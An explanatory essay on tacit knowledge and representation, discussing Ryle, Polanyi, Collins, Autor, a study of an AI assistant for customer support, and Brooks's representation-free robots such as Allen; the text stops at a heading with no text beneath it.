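# Tacit Knowledge, Smooth Coping and Representation-Free AI

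## What "tacit", "explicit" and "representation" mean

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. Explicit knowledge takes the form of words, rules or formulas that another person could follow. A bread recipe is explicit, while a baker's feel for when the dough has been kneaded enough is mostly tacit, and apprentices learn it through practice.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the term into philosophy in the mid-twentieth century, and others drew larger conclusions from the same sort of fact. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied people such as fire commanders, concluded that experts mostly recognise what to do and seldom compare options. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and concluded that much skill needs no internal representation of the world. Many cognitive scientists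 hold instead that skill rests on representations the skilled person is unaware of. Part of this disagreement is about facts, and the rest arises because writers use a few words in different senses.

### Four claims about a cyclist

Consider a woman who cycles to work, a case close to Polanyi's own favourite example. She cannot say how she keeps her balance, and if someone presses her she may well give an explanation that is false. People describe her situation in four ways, often as if they were one:

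- She cannot state what she knows.
- She is not conscious of it.
- Nothing inside her stands for it.
- No outside observer could find it.

The claims get stronger down the list. None follows from the one above it, though it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

A person can be conscious of something without being able to state it. A cyclist may distinctly feel the bicycle start to tip but be unable to say how far or how fast. Most people can tell a clarinet from an oboe by ear but would struggle to describe the difference.

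A person may also be unconscious of something that a state inside her represents. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of someone walking along a street. Her eyes take in the direction of the path and the movement of other people, and some process continually adjusts her gait so that she doesn't fall or bump into anyone. She need not be aware of any of this, but Shea counts it as a kind of reasoning because it runs through a series of internal states that are about the world. He could be wrong about walking, but the idea of an unconscious representation is still coherent. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, even treats subconscious maps and feature detectors as the model cases of representation, ahead of conscious perceptions.

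Even if nothing inside the cyclist stands for anything to do with balance, an observer could still discover how she balances. Physicists can write down the law of a pendulum's swing, although the pendulum contains no copy of it. Similarly, an engineer could fix sensors to the bicycle, record how far it leans and how far she turns the handlebars, and look for an equation that links the two.

The claims also have different subjects. Whether the cyclist can state her knowledge, or is aware of it, is a question about her as a person, while whether something in her stands for the bicycle's lean is a question about her parts. Philosophers call these the personal and subpersonal levels, and on the standard view, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, one can explain a mind at either level. Interviews with cyclists are good evidence about the personal level but weak evidence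 about what a cyclist's nervous system contains.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. His best example is chess. He asks what truths a clever player knows that a stupid opponent doesn't. The clever player could tell the opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of, and the opponent could memorize them all, recite them on demand and still play badly.

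Ryle's target was a picture of intelligent action that he called the intellectualist legend. On this picture, as Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, explains, an intelligent act comes in two parts: the person first theorises about what to do and then carries it out. Ryle's main argument against it is a regress:

1. Suppose that every intelligent act needs an earlier act of consulting a rule.
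2. A person can consult rules well or badly. The chess player has to call up the right maxim at the right moment, see that it fits the position on the board, and see which move it recommends.
3. Consulting a rule well is therefore itself an intelligent act. By the supposition it needs an earlier consultation, this time of a rule about which rules to use.
4. That earlier consultation can also go well or badly, so it needs another before it, and so on without end.
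5. The player would have to complete an endless series of consultations before making one intelligent move. Players do make intelligent moves, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compares the situation to a world in which nobody has any money and everybody hopes to borrow some. *Acting automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) uses the everyday example of instructions that call for a screwdriver. To follow them, a reader must already know what a screw is and how to use the tool. If that knowledge also had to come from instructions, the reader would need more instructions to apply those, and so on, and could never start the job.

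Ryle's argument works well against the view that skilled people consult rules, but it is much weaker against the view that they have internal representations. A nerve signal that makes a cyclist's hands turn the handlebars has its effect without anyone having to pick the right maxim at the right moment, so no further rule is needed to explain how. Ryle considered the reply that a skilled player knows the maxims "implicitly", and he dismissed it as an evasion because a fool might also know them implicitly and still not apply them. His answer succeeds if implicit knowledge is a set of truths that someone must then apply, but not if it is an internal state whose whole function is to steer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* also reads him narrowly, as denying that intelligence requires special internal acts. On that reading, his denial can't be recast as an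 argument against internal states of grasping a truth.

Even the distinction between the two sorts of knowledge is disputed. Jason Stanley, at first with Timothy Williamson, has argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and has accused Ryle of attacking a straw man. If Stanley is right, the cyclist knows some truth about how to balance. She may still be unable to put it into words, so the four claims about her remain separate.

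Ryle accepted some of those claims and rejected others. He wrote that experts in a discipline "cannot tell us what they know", but he thought other people could often work it out. He said Izaak Walton had done so for fishing, Mrs Beeton for cooking and Aristotle for reasoning, each by extracting principles from the practice of people who already had the skill. Such principles help beginners, though skilled people do without them.

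He also distinguished skill from blind habit. A circus seal can perform a complicated trick through drill alone, but a recruit who learns to shoot or read a map also learns to judge his own performance and correct his mistakes, so his skill can be intelligent even when it is tacit.

### Three tests for a representation

Researchers use "representation" freely. In machine learning it often means any internal state of a network. Ramsey (2007) complains in *Representation Reconsidered* that in many places it has come to mean little more than an inner state that causes something. By that definition, the cyclist trivially has representations, because something in her nervous system causes her hands to move. This would make Dreyfus and Brooks wrong by definition, so a useful definition has to be narrow enough that they could be right.

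Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) offers three criteria for representation that many philosophers of cognitive science would accept in some form. Put generally, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the state for that information, and the state can be wrong.

Carrying information is a matter of correlation. Smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers carry information about temperature, to take two of the examples in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Yetman uses the standard measure, mutual information:

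*I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)*

Here *H(X)* is the entropy of *X*, the average surprise at learning its value, and *H(X|Y)* is the average surprise that remains once *Y* is known. Suppose a bicycle leans left half the time and right half the time. Learning which way it leans then gives one bit of information. If a nerve signal matches the lean nine times out of ten, whichever way the bicycle leans, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the signal carries about 0.53 bits of information about the lean. A signal unrelated to the lean carries no information about it.

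Information of this kind is common. The measure is symmetrical, so smoke and fire carry the same amount of information about each other. As Shea points out, any one state also correlates with many conditions at once, and correlation alone cannot determine which of them the state is about.

The requirement of use rules out information that a state carries but that nothing uses. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. Someone who finds her way by the map uses its information about the streets, while someone who soaks up spilled milk with it uses only the paper. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to find their way, so the map does not represent the ink. We can test for use by altering the state and checking whether behaviour changes as the supposed content predicts.

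Representations can also be wrong. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, deep in the brain, fire according to where the rat is, and the rat relies on them to reach food elsewhere. If the cells misrepresent its position, it sets off in the wrong direction. Shea stresses that such errors explain why behaviour fails, and often how. For example, a man who thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is misses his train by nearly fifteen minutes. Smoke without fire is not wrong in this way, though it may mislead a passer-by.

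Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply the tests. Harding calls them building blocks for a theory and does not offer a strict definition. Yetman splits the information and use tests into four conditions and omits the error test. Ramsey thinks the possibility of error is part of what "representation" ordinarily means, and Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that agents need misrepresentation to learn from their mistakes. Keeping the error test seems wise because it helps distinguish a state that stands for a bicycle's lean from one that merely transmits a push.

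Even all three tests together are fairly easy to pass. A sensor that measures lean and drives a small motor on the handlebars passes them, because its signal carries information, the motor responds to that signal, and a sticky sensor would give a wrong reading. Ramsey would still not count the signal as a representation. In what he calls the job description challenge, he asks what a state does as a representation that an ordinary causal description leaves out. He argues that detectors fail this challenge because calling them links in a causal chain explains just as much. Grush (2008), in a review of *Representation Reconsidered*, describes the worry that if such links were representations, an immune system's responses would represent diseases. Ramsey objects in a similar way to "tacit representation", the idea that whatever machinery produces a skill thereby represents the know-how, because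 every disposition would then be a representation and the term would explain nothing.

For Ramsey, one way a structure can meet the challenge is by serving as a model of something else, which a system can use to solve problems about that thing offline. This is close to the usual sense of "internal model", which is a set of representations from which a system can work out how the world is or what an action would lead to. Machine-learning researchers call this a "world model". The distinction between an internal model and representations in general matters because a skill might not need an internal model but still depend on simpler representations, such as a signal for lean.

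A skill might also work without either. Yetman mentions reflexes, which link a stimulus directly to a response, and continuous loops in which perception guides action and action changes what the animal perceives next. We need to find out case by case whether a given skill works like that.

### Symbolic AI: Shakey and MYCIN

Dreyfus and Brooks criticized a particular kind of representation, the explicit symbol. Much of artificial intelligence relied on such symbols from the 1950s into the 1980s, an approach called symbolic AI. A symbol in this sense is a discrete item in a computer's memory, such as an entry recording that block A is on the table. A program can look the entry up, combine it with a rule or delete it, and a programmer can read it.

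Information can also be held in a pattern spread over many units, as in a neural network. The fact that the block is on the table then corresponds to a set of values across perhaps hundreds of units, each of which also takes part in many other patterns. Such a pattern can carry information, guide behaviour and be wrong, so an argument against symbols does not by itself rule out representations. Ramsey doubts that most network-based theories of the mind contain real representations. Grush replies that Ramsey confuses the kind of machinery with the kind of representation, and that machinery quite unlike a symbolic program can use an internal model.

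The classic symbolic robot was Shakey, which engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes the design that Shakey shared with other early mobile robots as a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. The robot sensed its surroundings and built a two- or three-dimensional model of them. A planner then used only the model, ignoring the actual room, to produce a plan that included a path to follow, and the robot carried out the plan. Brooks reports that these machines were painfully slow, even though they ran on the most powerful computers available and moved about in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing changed. They spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model. Brooks was arguing for robots with no central model, so he had reason to dwell on the faults.

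Shakey's model passes all three tests for representation. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly moved a block during a run. Shakey did not perceive the move, and might discover it later only if the block mattered to its task. Until then, the model had the block in the wrong place, and any plan that relied on the block's position was wrong too.

MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, applied the symbolic approach to expertise. It was an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's judgement using rules that specialists have helped to write. MYCIN had several hundred rules about bacterial infections. A typical rule was, roughly, that if the organism takes up a certain stain, is round and grows in chains, there is fairly strong evidence that it is a streptococcus. The program started from a possible conclusion, worked backwards to the facts that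 would support it, prompted the doctor for any that were missing, and then recommended antibiotics.

Tacit knowledge is an obvious difficulty for a program of this kind, because its builders depend on what experts can state. If a physician cannot say how she recognises a very sick patient, the builders have no rule to type in. This is a serious objection to asking experts for rules, but it does not settle whether a machine could learn the same skill from examples, or whether it would form representations in doing so.

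### Weights and activations

Neural networks learn from examples or from trial and error. A network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation:

*a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)*

The *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is a constant that training also sets. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors or increase its rewards, and afterwards the weights normally stay fixed. The weights therefore store what the network has learned, while the activations are its response to the current input and change with each new one. Harding looks for representations among the activations. She divides the network at some layer, so that the earlier part turns an input into a list of activations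 and the later part turns that list into an output, and asks what the list represents for the later part.

A very small network could learn to balance a bicycle. Its inputs would be the bicycle's lean and how fast the lean is growing, and its output would be an angle for the handlebars. A learned mapping like this, from what an agent observes to what it does, is called a policy. If the network has a single unit, its two weights and constant determine how sharply to steer for a given lean. Anyone who looks at them can write down the balancing rule, although the network contains no separate statement of the rule and cannot produce one. Large networks have billions of weights, and although all of them can be inspected, hardly any means much by itself. Researchers therefore look for representations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given fact from the activations, and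 with interventions, in which they change the activations and observe what the network does.

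## Polanyi on knowledge that cannot be told

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, came to the idea of tacit knowledge through science. He could find no rule for deciding which problem to pursue or which hunch to trust, though some scientists are clearly better at this than others. He thought these choices took a skill like seeing or cycling, and he worked out the structure of such skills in papers and lectures in the 1960s.

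Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the cyclist who cannot say how she stays upright. He thinks she still knows the details of how she does it, because it would be odd to grant that she knows how to ride but deny that she knows how to coordinate the movements that riding consists of. He wants to explain why she can't report these details.

### Relying on clues

He explains this by distinguishing people's focal awareness of what they are attending to from their subsidiary awareness of what they rely on to attend to it. For example, someone who uses a blind man's stick for the first time feels it jerk against his palm. With practice he stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip of the stick touching a kerb or a wall. He still relies on the jerks, but he now attends from them to the objects that cause them. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) says that the object at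 the far end of the stick has become the meaning of the jerks.

People can usually say what they are attending to. The man with the stick can report a kerb, and a cyclist can report a bend in the road. But they know the jerks of the stick and the movements of their muscles only through what these contribute to detecting the kerb or following the bend, so they can say little about them.

Recognising a face works in the same way. We can pick out a friend among thousands, but any description we give of him would fit many other people. Polanyi mentions that the British police kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but this was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice called Gold, he hesitated, and he recognised Gold only when he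 saw a film of him walking. The police file also counts slightly against Polanyi, because a witness who can't describe a chin may still be able to choose the right one from a set. How much people can tell therefore depends partly on the means they have for telling it.

Polanyi also holds that the two kinds of awareness exclude each other. A pianist who concentrates on her fingers can paralyse herself, and a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. If you repeat the word "table" twenty times and listen to the sound, it loses its meaning. In 1962 he presented this as a point of logic, since nobody can rely on a thing for the sake of something else while attending exclusively to the thing itself. That is true, but only because of the word "exclusively". A pianist can notice her fingers a little while she listens to the music. By 1966 Polanyi accepted that the loss of meaning is "hardly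 ever complete". How far attention harms skilled performance is a question for experiments rather than logic, and psychologists have since run them on golfers and other athletes.

Subsidiary awareness, in Polanyi's sense, can be conscious or unconscious. His example of the conscious kind is a skier racing down a slope, who is intensely aware of his whole body but can't state the principles by which he keeps his balance. For the unconscious kind, he cites an experiment by Ralph Hefferline and colleagues, in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. Polanyi's theory therefore implies that the cyclist cannot state what she knows, but it leaves open whether she is conscious of it.

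The theory also allows that something inside her may stand for what she knows. Polanyi discusses a skewed room, built by the psychologist Adelbert Ames, that looks normal from one viewing point but makes a boy in one corner seem taller than a man in the other. Polanyi calls this a case of mistaken tacit knowing and attributes it to the countless normal rooms the viewer has seen before. Whatever the viewer has retained from those rooms carries information about rooms, affects what he sees and can mislead him, so it comes close to passing all three tests for a representation. Polanyi objected to the idea that the viewer reasons unconsciously from a premise such as "all rooms are rectangular". The viewer could have started from the equally reasonable premise that boys are smaller than men and concluded that the room was crooked, so unconscious reasoning doesn't explain why he sees the illusion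 instead. Like Ryle, Polanyi was arguing against hidden rule-following, and his theory gives Dreyfus and Brooks little help against representations in general.

### The bicycle formula

Polanyi knew the physics of cycling perfectly well. When a bicycle starts to fall to one side, the rider should steer a curve towards that side. The radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of her speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Written out in full, the rule is:

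*r = v² / (g tan α)*

Here *r* is the radius of the curve, *v* is the speed, *α* is the angle of lean from the vertical, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For small angles the tangent is almost proportional to the angle, which gives Polanyi's simpler version. Gravity tips a leaning bicycle further over, while riding in a curve tends to throw it outwards, back towards the upright. This second effect grows with speed and with the tightness of the curve, and the formula gives the radius at which the two effects cancel.

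If the cyclist rides at 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour) and leans by 5°, the formula gives a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. If she leans by 10°, the radius is about 14 metres. At half the speed and a lean of 5°, it is about 7 metres, so slow riders have to turn the handlebars much more. These curves only stop the lean from growing, and she needs a slightly tighter one to come upright again.

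In *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, a lecture at Duke University, Polanyi (1964) remarked that none of this would help someone who cannot ride. To use the formula, she would have to measure her lean and speed, work out the radius, and convert it into a movement of the handlebars. On a bicycle with a metre between the axles, she would need to turn the front wheel by about 2° for the 29-metre curve and 4° for the 14-metre one. By the time she had the answer, the bicycle would have fallen further and she would need a different answer. She also feels herself tipping rather than perceiving her lean as a number of degrees, and she can't learn from the formula what a lean of 5° feels like.

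Polanyi's example of spectacles that swap left and right suggests that the arithmetic is not the only obstacle. The rule for these spectacles is very simple: whatever looks to be on the left is on the right. The wearer knows this from the first minute but still blunders about for days. Eventually he learns to find his way, without knowing how he does it. George Stratton, who pioneered such experiments in 1896, needed eight days. Another experienced wearer, whose spectacles turned everything upside down, said he hadn't thought about which way up things were until somebody asked him.

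Polanyi argues that explicit knowledge always depends on someone's tacit ability to understand and use it, so "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". For example, someone who has never seen a car could learn a driving manual by heart. To drive, she would still have to find out which objects the words refer to and what it is like to follow the instructions. More text would not help, for the reason Ryle gave about rules. As she improves, she thinks less about the manual and relies on her skill instead.

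Like Ryle's regress, this argument has a limit. It shows that a statement cannot apply itself, but not that whatever applies it must be indescribable. A motor that steered a bicycle by the formula would apply it, and the motor's engineer could describe every circuit. Polanyi would presumably answer that such a machine knows nothing, since he thought we should refuse to ascribe thought to a machine however perfectly it reproduced the outward actions. That answer protects his conclusion about knowledge but leaves open which skills a machine could perform.

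### The limits of motion studies

Physicists can write down the formula, so someone other than the rider can evidently state part of what her skill consists in. Polanyi accepts that motion studies, in which observers break a performance into its component movements, can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that trainers may find the results useful. He also allows that we might find out how cyclists keep their balance. He says none of this contradicts his view, because people could ride before anyone had found this out.

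But Polanyi also claims that motion studies are "always incomplete", because nobody can acquire a skill merely by learning its fragments. The learner must also discover the knack of coordinating them. This is good evidence about how people learn skills, but weak evidence that a skill can't be fully described. The bicycle formula describes the coordination itself, since it links lean, speed and steering, yet it is useless to a learner. So an observer could in principle describe a skill completely, and the description could still be useless for teaching it.

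Polanyi is more convincing about teaching. He argues that passing on a skill does not show that a teacher can tell what he knows, because his instructions always rely on the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry them out. A medical student may learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but he has to practise at the bedside before he can recognise it in a patient. His teachers could not tell him what he discovers there by his own effort, and he cannot tell it to anyone else afterwards.

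### The shock-syllable experiment

Polanyi found experimental support in work that the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary published in 1949 and 1951. By Polanyi's account, they showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but when questioned they could not identify those syllables. Lazarus and McCleary called this process "subception". Polanyi liked the experiment because it removed the seeming contradiction in a person speaking of things he knows and cannot tell. In this case, the experimenter could say what the participant knew.

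The actual design was rather different. Lazarus and McCleary first showed participants ten syllables clearly and followed five of them with shocks, until those five made the participants sweat slightly, as measured through the skin. They then flashed the syllables too briefly for reliable recognition and asked which one had appeared. Even when participants named the wrong syllable, their skin responded significantly more often to shock syllables than to the others. The experiment therefore tested whether participants could report which syllable they had just seen, not whether they could say which syllables brought shocks.

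The psychologist Charles Eriksen challenged the interpretation in 1956. One difficulty is that a single guess doesn't reveal everything a person has consciously seen. Suppose a participant glimpses the letter V, and two of the syllables begin with V, but only one of them brings a shock. She guesses the harmless one, but she sweats because she knows it may have been the other. Her sweating and her answer both depend on the same conscious glimpse. Adams (1957), in *Laboratory Studies of Behavior Without Awareness*, thought the finding might also be hard to reproduce. The only effect he considered easy to reproduce was that people who know what they are supposed to tell apart, and believe they are only guessing, still do better than chance. Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had already found this in 1884 with small changes of weight on a fingertip.

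Polanyi wrote in 1966 that Eriksen had changed his mind and, in a 1960 survey, had confirmed the Lazarus and McCleary results as evidence of subception. This is hard to reconcile with Eriksen's conclusion. Blake (2020), in *Reflections on Eriksen's seminal essay on discrimination, performance and learning without awareness*, quotes him as finding "no convincing evidence" that people respond differently to stimuli too weak for them to tell apart in words. Eriksen did accept that behaviour can depend on cues that people perceive clearly but don't know they are using, and he thought we use such cues constantly to judge depth, shape and size.

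Polanyi's theory depends on little more than the fact that we can see the features of a friend's face without knowing which ones we rely on to recognize it. Polanyi said he would not have relied so heavily on subception if he hadn't already had richer evidence from the psychology of perception. The shock-syllable experiment was never strong support for his theory, which doesn't need it.

Later doubts concerned learning. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* explains that researchers in this field commonly measure both performance and awareness. In a typical experiment, participants press keys as quickly as they can in response to signals that, unknown to them, follow a repeating pattern. Participants get faster with practice and slow down sharply when the experimenter changes the pattern, yet they cannot describe it. David Shanks and Mark St John argued in a 1994 review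 that results like this rarely establish unconscious learning. The awareness test has to cover the information that improves performance, and it has to be sensitive enough to detect everything the participant is conscious of. For example, a participant may have noticed that one signal often follows another. This would make her faster, but she may not mention it if asked for the rule behind the whole series. She might do much better if asked to recognise short pieces of it.

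The dispute continues, partly because researchers use different standards of awareness. In *New methods, old questions*, Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain that on an objective standard, anyone who can tell two stimuli apart better than chance counts as aware of them, while on a subjective standard, a person who does so but reports seeing nothing counts as unaware. Polanyi's main claim is about what people can put into words, so it could still be true even if no perception counts as unconscious on the objective standard. But Shanks and St John's criticism is still relevant to his claim, because people may seem unable to tell what they know when nobody has asked them the right question.

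### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among laser builders. In the early 1970s he studied British groups trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of carbon dioxide laser, after a Canadian defence laboratory had announced one. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he reported that no group he knew of had built a working laser from published articles alone. Every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had one working, and some groups failed even with that contact. Some of the missing knowledge was mundane, and the builders could put it into words once they noticed it. For instance, certain electrical leads had to be short, but a circuit diagram doesn't show how long a wire is, and at first the builders did not realise that the length mattered.

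Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why people don't tell it. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he calls knowledge relational if people could state it but don't, because they want to keep it secret, don't realise that others lack it, or haven't noticed that it matters. The length of the laser's leads is relational knowledge. Somatic knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. If bicycles fell over much more slowly, as they would in very weak gravity, a rider could follow the formula step by step. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a shared way of life. To cycle through a city, a rider has to judge whether a driver will give way, and the conventions differ between countries and change over time. Collins thinks people learn these conventions only by living among others who follow them,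 and he doubts that a machine could do the same.

This makes Polanyi's claim easier to assess. Relational knowledge is tacit only because of circumstances. An outsider can write down a formula for somatic knowledge, even if no learner can use it. Collective knowledge is the best candidate for knowledge that nobody could ever state in full, because it has no fixed set of conventions to write down. It is less clear than Collins supposed that machines cannot acquire it, since language models have learned many social conventions from text.

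### Autor's paradox and learning from examples

The economist David Autor applied Polanyi's idea to employment in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He calls the fact that we know more than we can tell "Polanyi's paradox". A programmer has to specify each step a computer will carry out. Programmers can do this for bookkeeping and much repetitive factory work, so computers and machines took over many of those jobs. Tasks that require judgement, common sense or physical adaptability are much harder to program, because the people who do them can't state the rules they follow. Autor used this to help explain why employment grew in both well-paid professional work and low-paid work such as cleaning and care, while middle-paid clerical and production jobs declined. MYCIN's builders had run into the same problem when they asked physicians for rules.

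Machine learning offers a way round the need to put such knowledge into words. To build a system that recognises faces, developers collect photographs with names attached and train a network on them, without anyone having to list the features that distinguish one face from another. Polanyi had assumed that computers could reproduce a mental process only if someone could state its steps, but that is no longer necessary. Autor discussed machine learning in 2014 but was unsure how far it would go. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has since written of "Polanyi's revenge", because developers now let machines learn tacitly even what people could have told them.

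In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied what this can do in a workplace. They used data on 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by text chat at a large software company. The company introduced an assistant based on a GPT language model, which the assistant's developers had trained further on earlier chats. The training data included how each chat had turned out and whether the agent was a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents got access at different times, so the economists could compare those who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it.

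With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant learned some of the best agents' unwritten practices and spread them to everyone else. Two further findings support this. Weaker agents began to write more like the strongest ones, and during outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something themselves. However, the company did not assign access at random throughout, and the assistant also pointed agents to technical documents, which were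 already explicit knowledge.

Text chat is also an unusually favourable case, because almost everything a good agent does for a customer is in the transcript. Some of the knowledge the assistant spread may have been tacit only in Collins's relational sense. A top agent might have been able to say which question she asks first and why, if anyone at the company had asked her.

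## Brooks on robots without a model of the world

Polanyi was concerned with what people know but can't say. Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked how much of a description of its surroundings a machine has to store before it can move about in them competently. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) concluded that explicit representations and models of the world get in the way of very simple intelligence, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. He also hypothesized that representation is the wrong unit of abstraction for building the bulkiest parts of an intelligent system.

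A robot uses the world as its own model if it checks its sensors whenever it needs a fact, instead of looking it up in memory. Shakey's stored model went out of date when the gremlin moved a block, which can't happen to the room itself. When Brooks wrote the paper, in 1986 and 1987, he had working robots to support the conclusion. The hypothesis also covers most of human intelligence, and he had no machine that came close to that.

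### Who does the abstracting

Brooks's main argument was that researchers did the hard part of a problem themselves when they chose the symbols their programs would use. In one standard puzzle, a hungry monkey is in a room with a box and some bananas that hang out of reach. The program received symbols for the box, the bananas and one thing being above another, and it had to work out that the monkey should push the box under the bananas and climb up. A short search solves the puzzle with those symbols. Brooks thought the hard part was looking at a real room and noticing that one of the many things in it is light enough to push and strong enough to stand on.

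Brooks made the same point about chairs. A programmer can easily type in that people can sit or stand on a chair. But real chairs differ in shape, size, material and softness, and no vision program of the 1980s could find an arbitrary chair in an arbitrary picture. The right description also depends on the task. Brooks (1990) pointed out in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what doesn't help anyone decide whether the bananas are rotten.

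This was a fair criticism of the programs of the time, but it is weaker as an argument against representations. It shows that the researchers did the abstracting for their programs, but it doesn't rule out a machine that learns to pick out chairs for itself and then uses what it has found to make a plan.

Brooks also appealed to evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that sensing and moving in a changing world are the hard parts of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once those are in place. He recognized that someone could instead conclude that progress sped up because symbols are so powerful, but replied that robots built around symbols had so far performed worse than his own.

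### The subsumption architecture

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. It consists of many finite state machines, devices that are always in one of a fixed number of states. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked, and a coin unlocks it until someone pushes through. Brooks's machines also have timers and a few registers that each hold a number. A machine changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out.

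Fixed wires connect the machines to one another, to the sensors and to the motors. The wires carry messages that are small numbers, typically of 8 or 16 bits, and each new message overwrites the last one. The machines all run at once, and no program supervises them.

The designer groups the machines into layers, each of which links sensing to action and produces a complete behaviour, such as keeping clear of obstacles. He builds the lowest layer, tests it in a real room until it works, and then adds another layer on top without changing the first. Shakey, by contrast, could do nothing useful until every stage of its cycle worked, from sensing to acting.

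Layers can conflict over where the robot should go, and Brooks provided two ways to resolve this. An inhibiting wire taps into an existing wire and briefly blocks its messages. A suppressing wire also blocks them but substitutes its own message, which the receiving machine treats as if it had come from the usual source. In the 1990 version, each block lasted two clock ticks, and a tick was 0.04 seconds in most of the robots. A higher layer therefore had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the lower layer took over again in less than a tenth of a second.

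None of this takes much computing. Brooks's group built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, that wandered, avoided obstacles and followed moving objects. Each car's three-layer program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates, and every message in it was a single bit.

### Allen crosses a room

Allen was the first robot of this kind. Its ring of twelve sonars measured the distance to the nearest object in each direction once a second, and it could estimate its own movements from the turning of its wheels. A separate computer simulated its network of finite state machines.

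The lowest layer, for avoidance, treats every sonar reading as an object that pushes the robot away. The push weakens with the square of the distance, and the layer adds up all twelve:

*F = −(u₁/d₁² + u₂/d₂² + … + u₁₂/d₁₂²)*

Here each *d* is a measured distance, and each *u* is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction of that sonar. Suppose a person stands 1 metre in front of Allen, a wall is 2 metres behind it, and the readings to the sides cancel out. The person contributes a push of 1 and the wall a push of 0.25 the other way, so the total is 0.75, away from the person. If the person steps forward to half a metre, the total rises to 3.75, five times as much. Allen moves only if the total exceeds a threshold. A separate reflex in the same layer stops the robot if it is driving forward and something is directly ahead.

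With the layers for wandering and exploring added, a few minutes in an office might go like this:

1. Allen is standing still with nothing close by. The pushes are too weak to exceed the threshold, so it stays where it is.
2. Someone walks up to it. The avoidance layer turns Allen away from the person and drives it off, and the other layers play no part.
3. The wandering layer produces a random heading, as it does about every ten seconds. It adds this heading, as a pull, to the pushes from the sonars. The sum suppresses the direction that the avoidance layer was sending to the motors.
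4. Allen passes near a chair. The wandering layer is still in control, but the chair's push is part of the sum, so the path bends around it. If somebody steps right in front, the stopping reflex in the avoidance layer works exactly as it did before.
5. Allen has come to rest again. The exploring layer inhibits wandering so that the robot stays put while it looks for a long stretch of open floor. It finds one, picks a spot 6 metres to the north, and sends out that heading in place of a random one.
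6. After 2 metres, a waste bin has pushed Allen 1 metre to the east. The exploring layer has been adding up the robot's movements from its wheels, so it has a figure for this detour. The goal is now 4 metres north and 1 metre west, and the layer sends a new heading about 14° west of north. It goes on correcting until Allen arrives.

Someone watching would probably say that Allen was nervous of people and then decided to go to the far side of the room. Brooks thought observers read a great deal into such behaviour. He liked the economist Herbert Simon's remark that the winding of an ant's path across a beach comes more from the beach than from the ant.

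Brooks reports that Allen did better than the Stanford Cart, an earlier robot with a central model, on comparable tasks while using much less computation. He admits that Allen's tasks were of a different kind from Shakey's. Allen could not have pushed a specified block to a specified place on command, though Shakey could not have dodged people in a busy office. The comparison with the Cart supports his conclusion about moving around obstacles but is little evidence about tasks like Shakey's.

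### What Brooks denies

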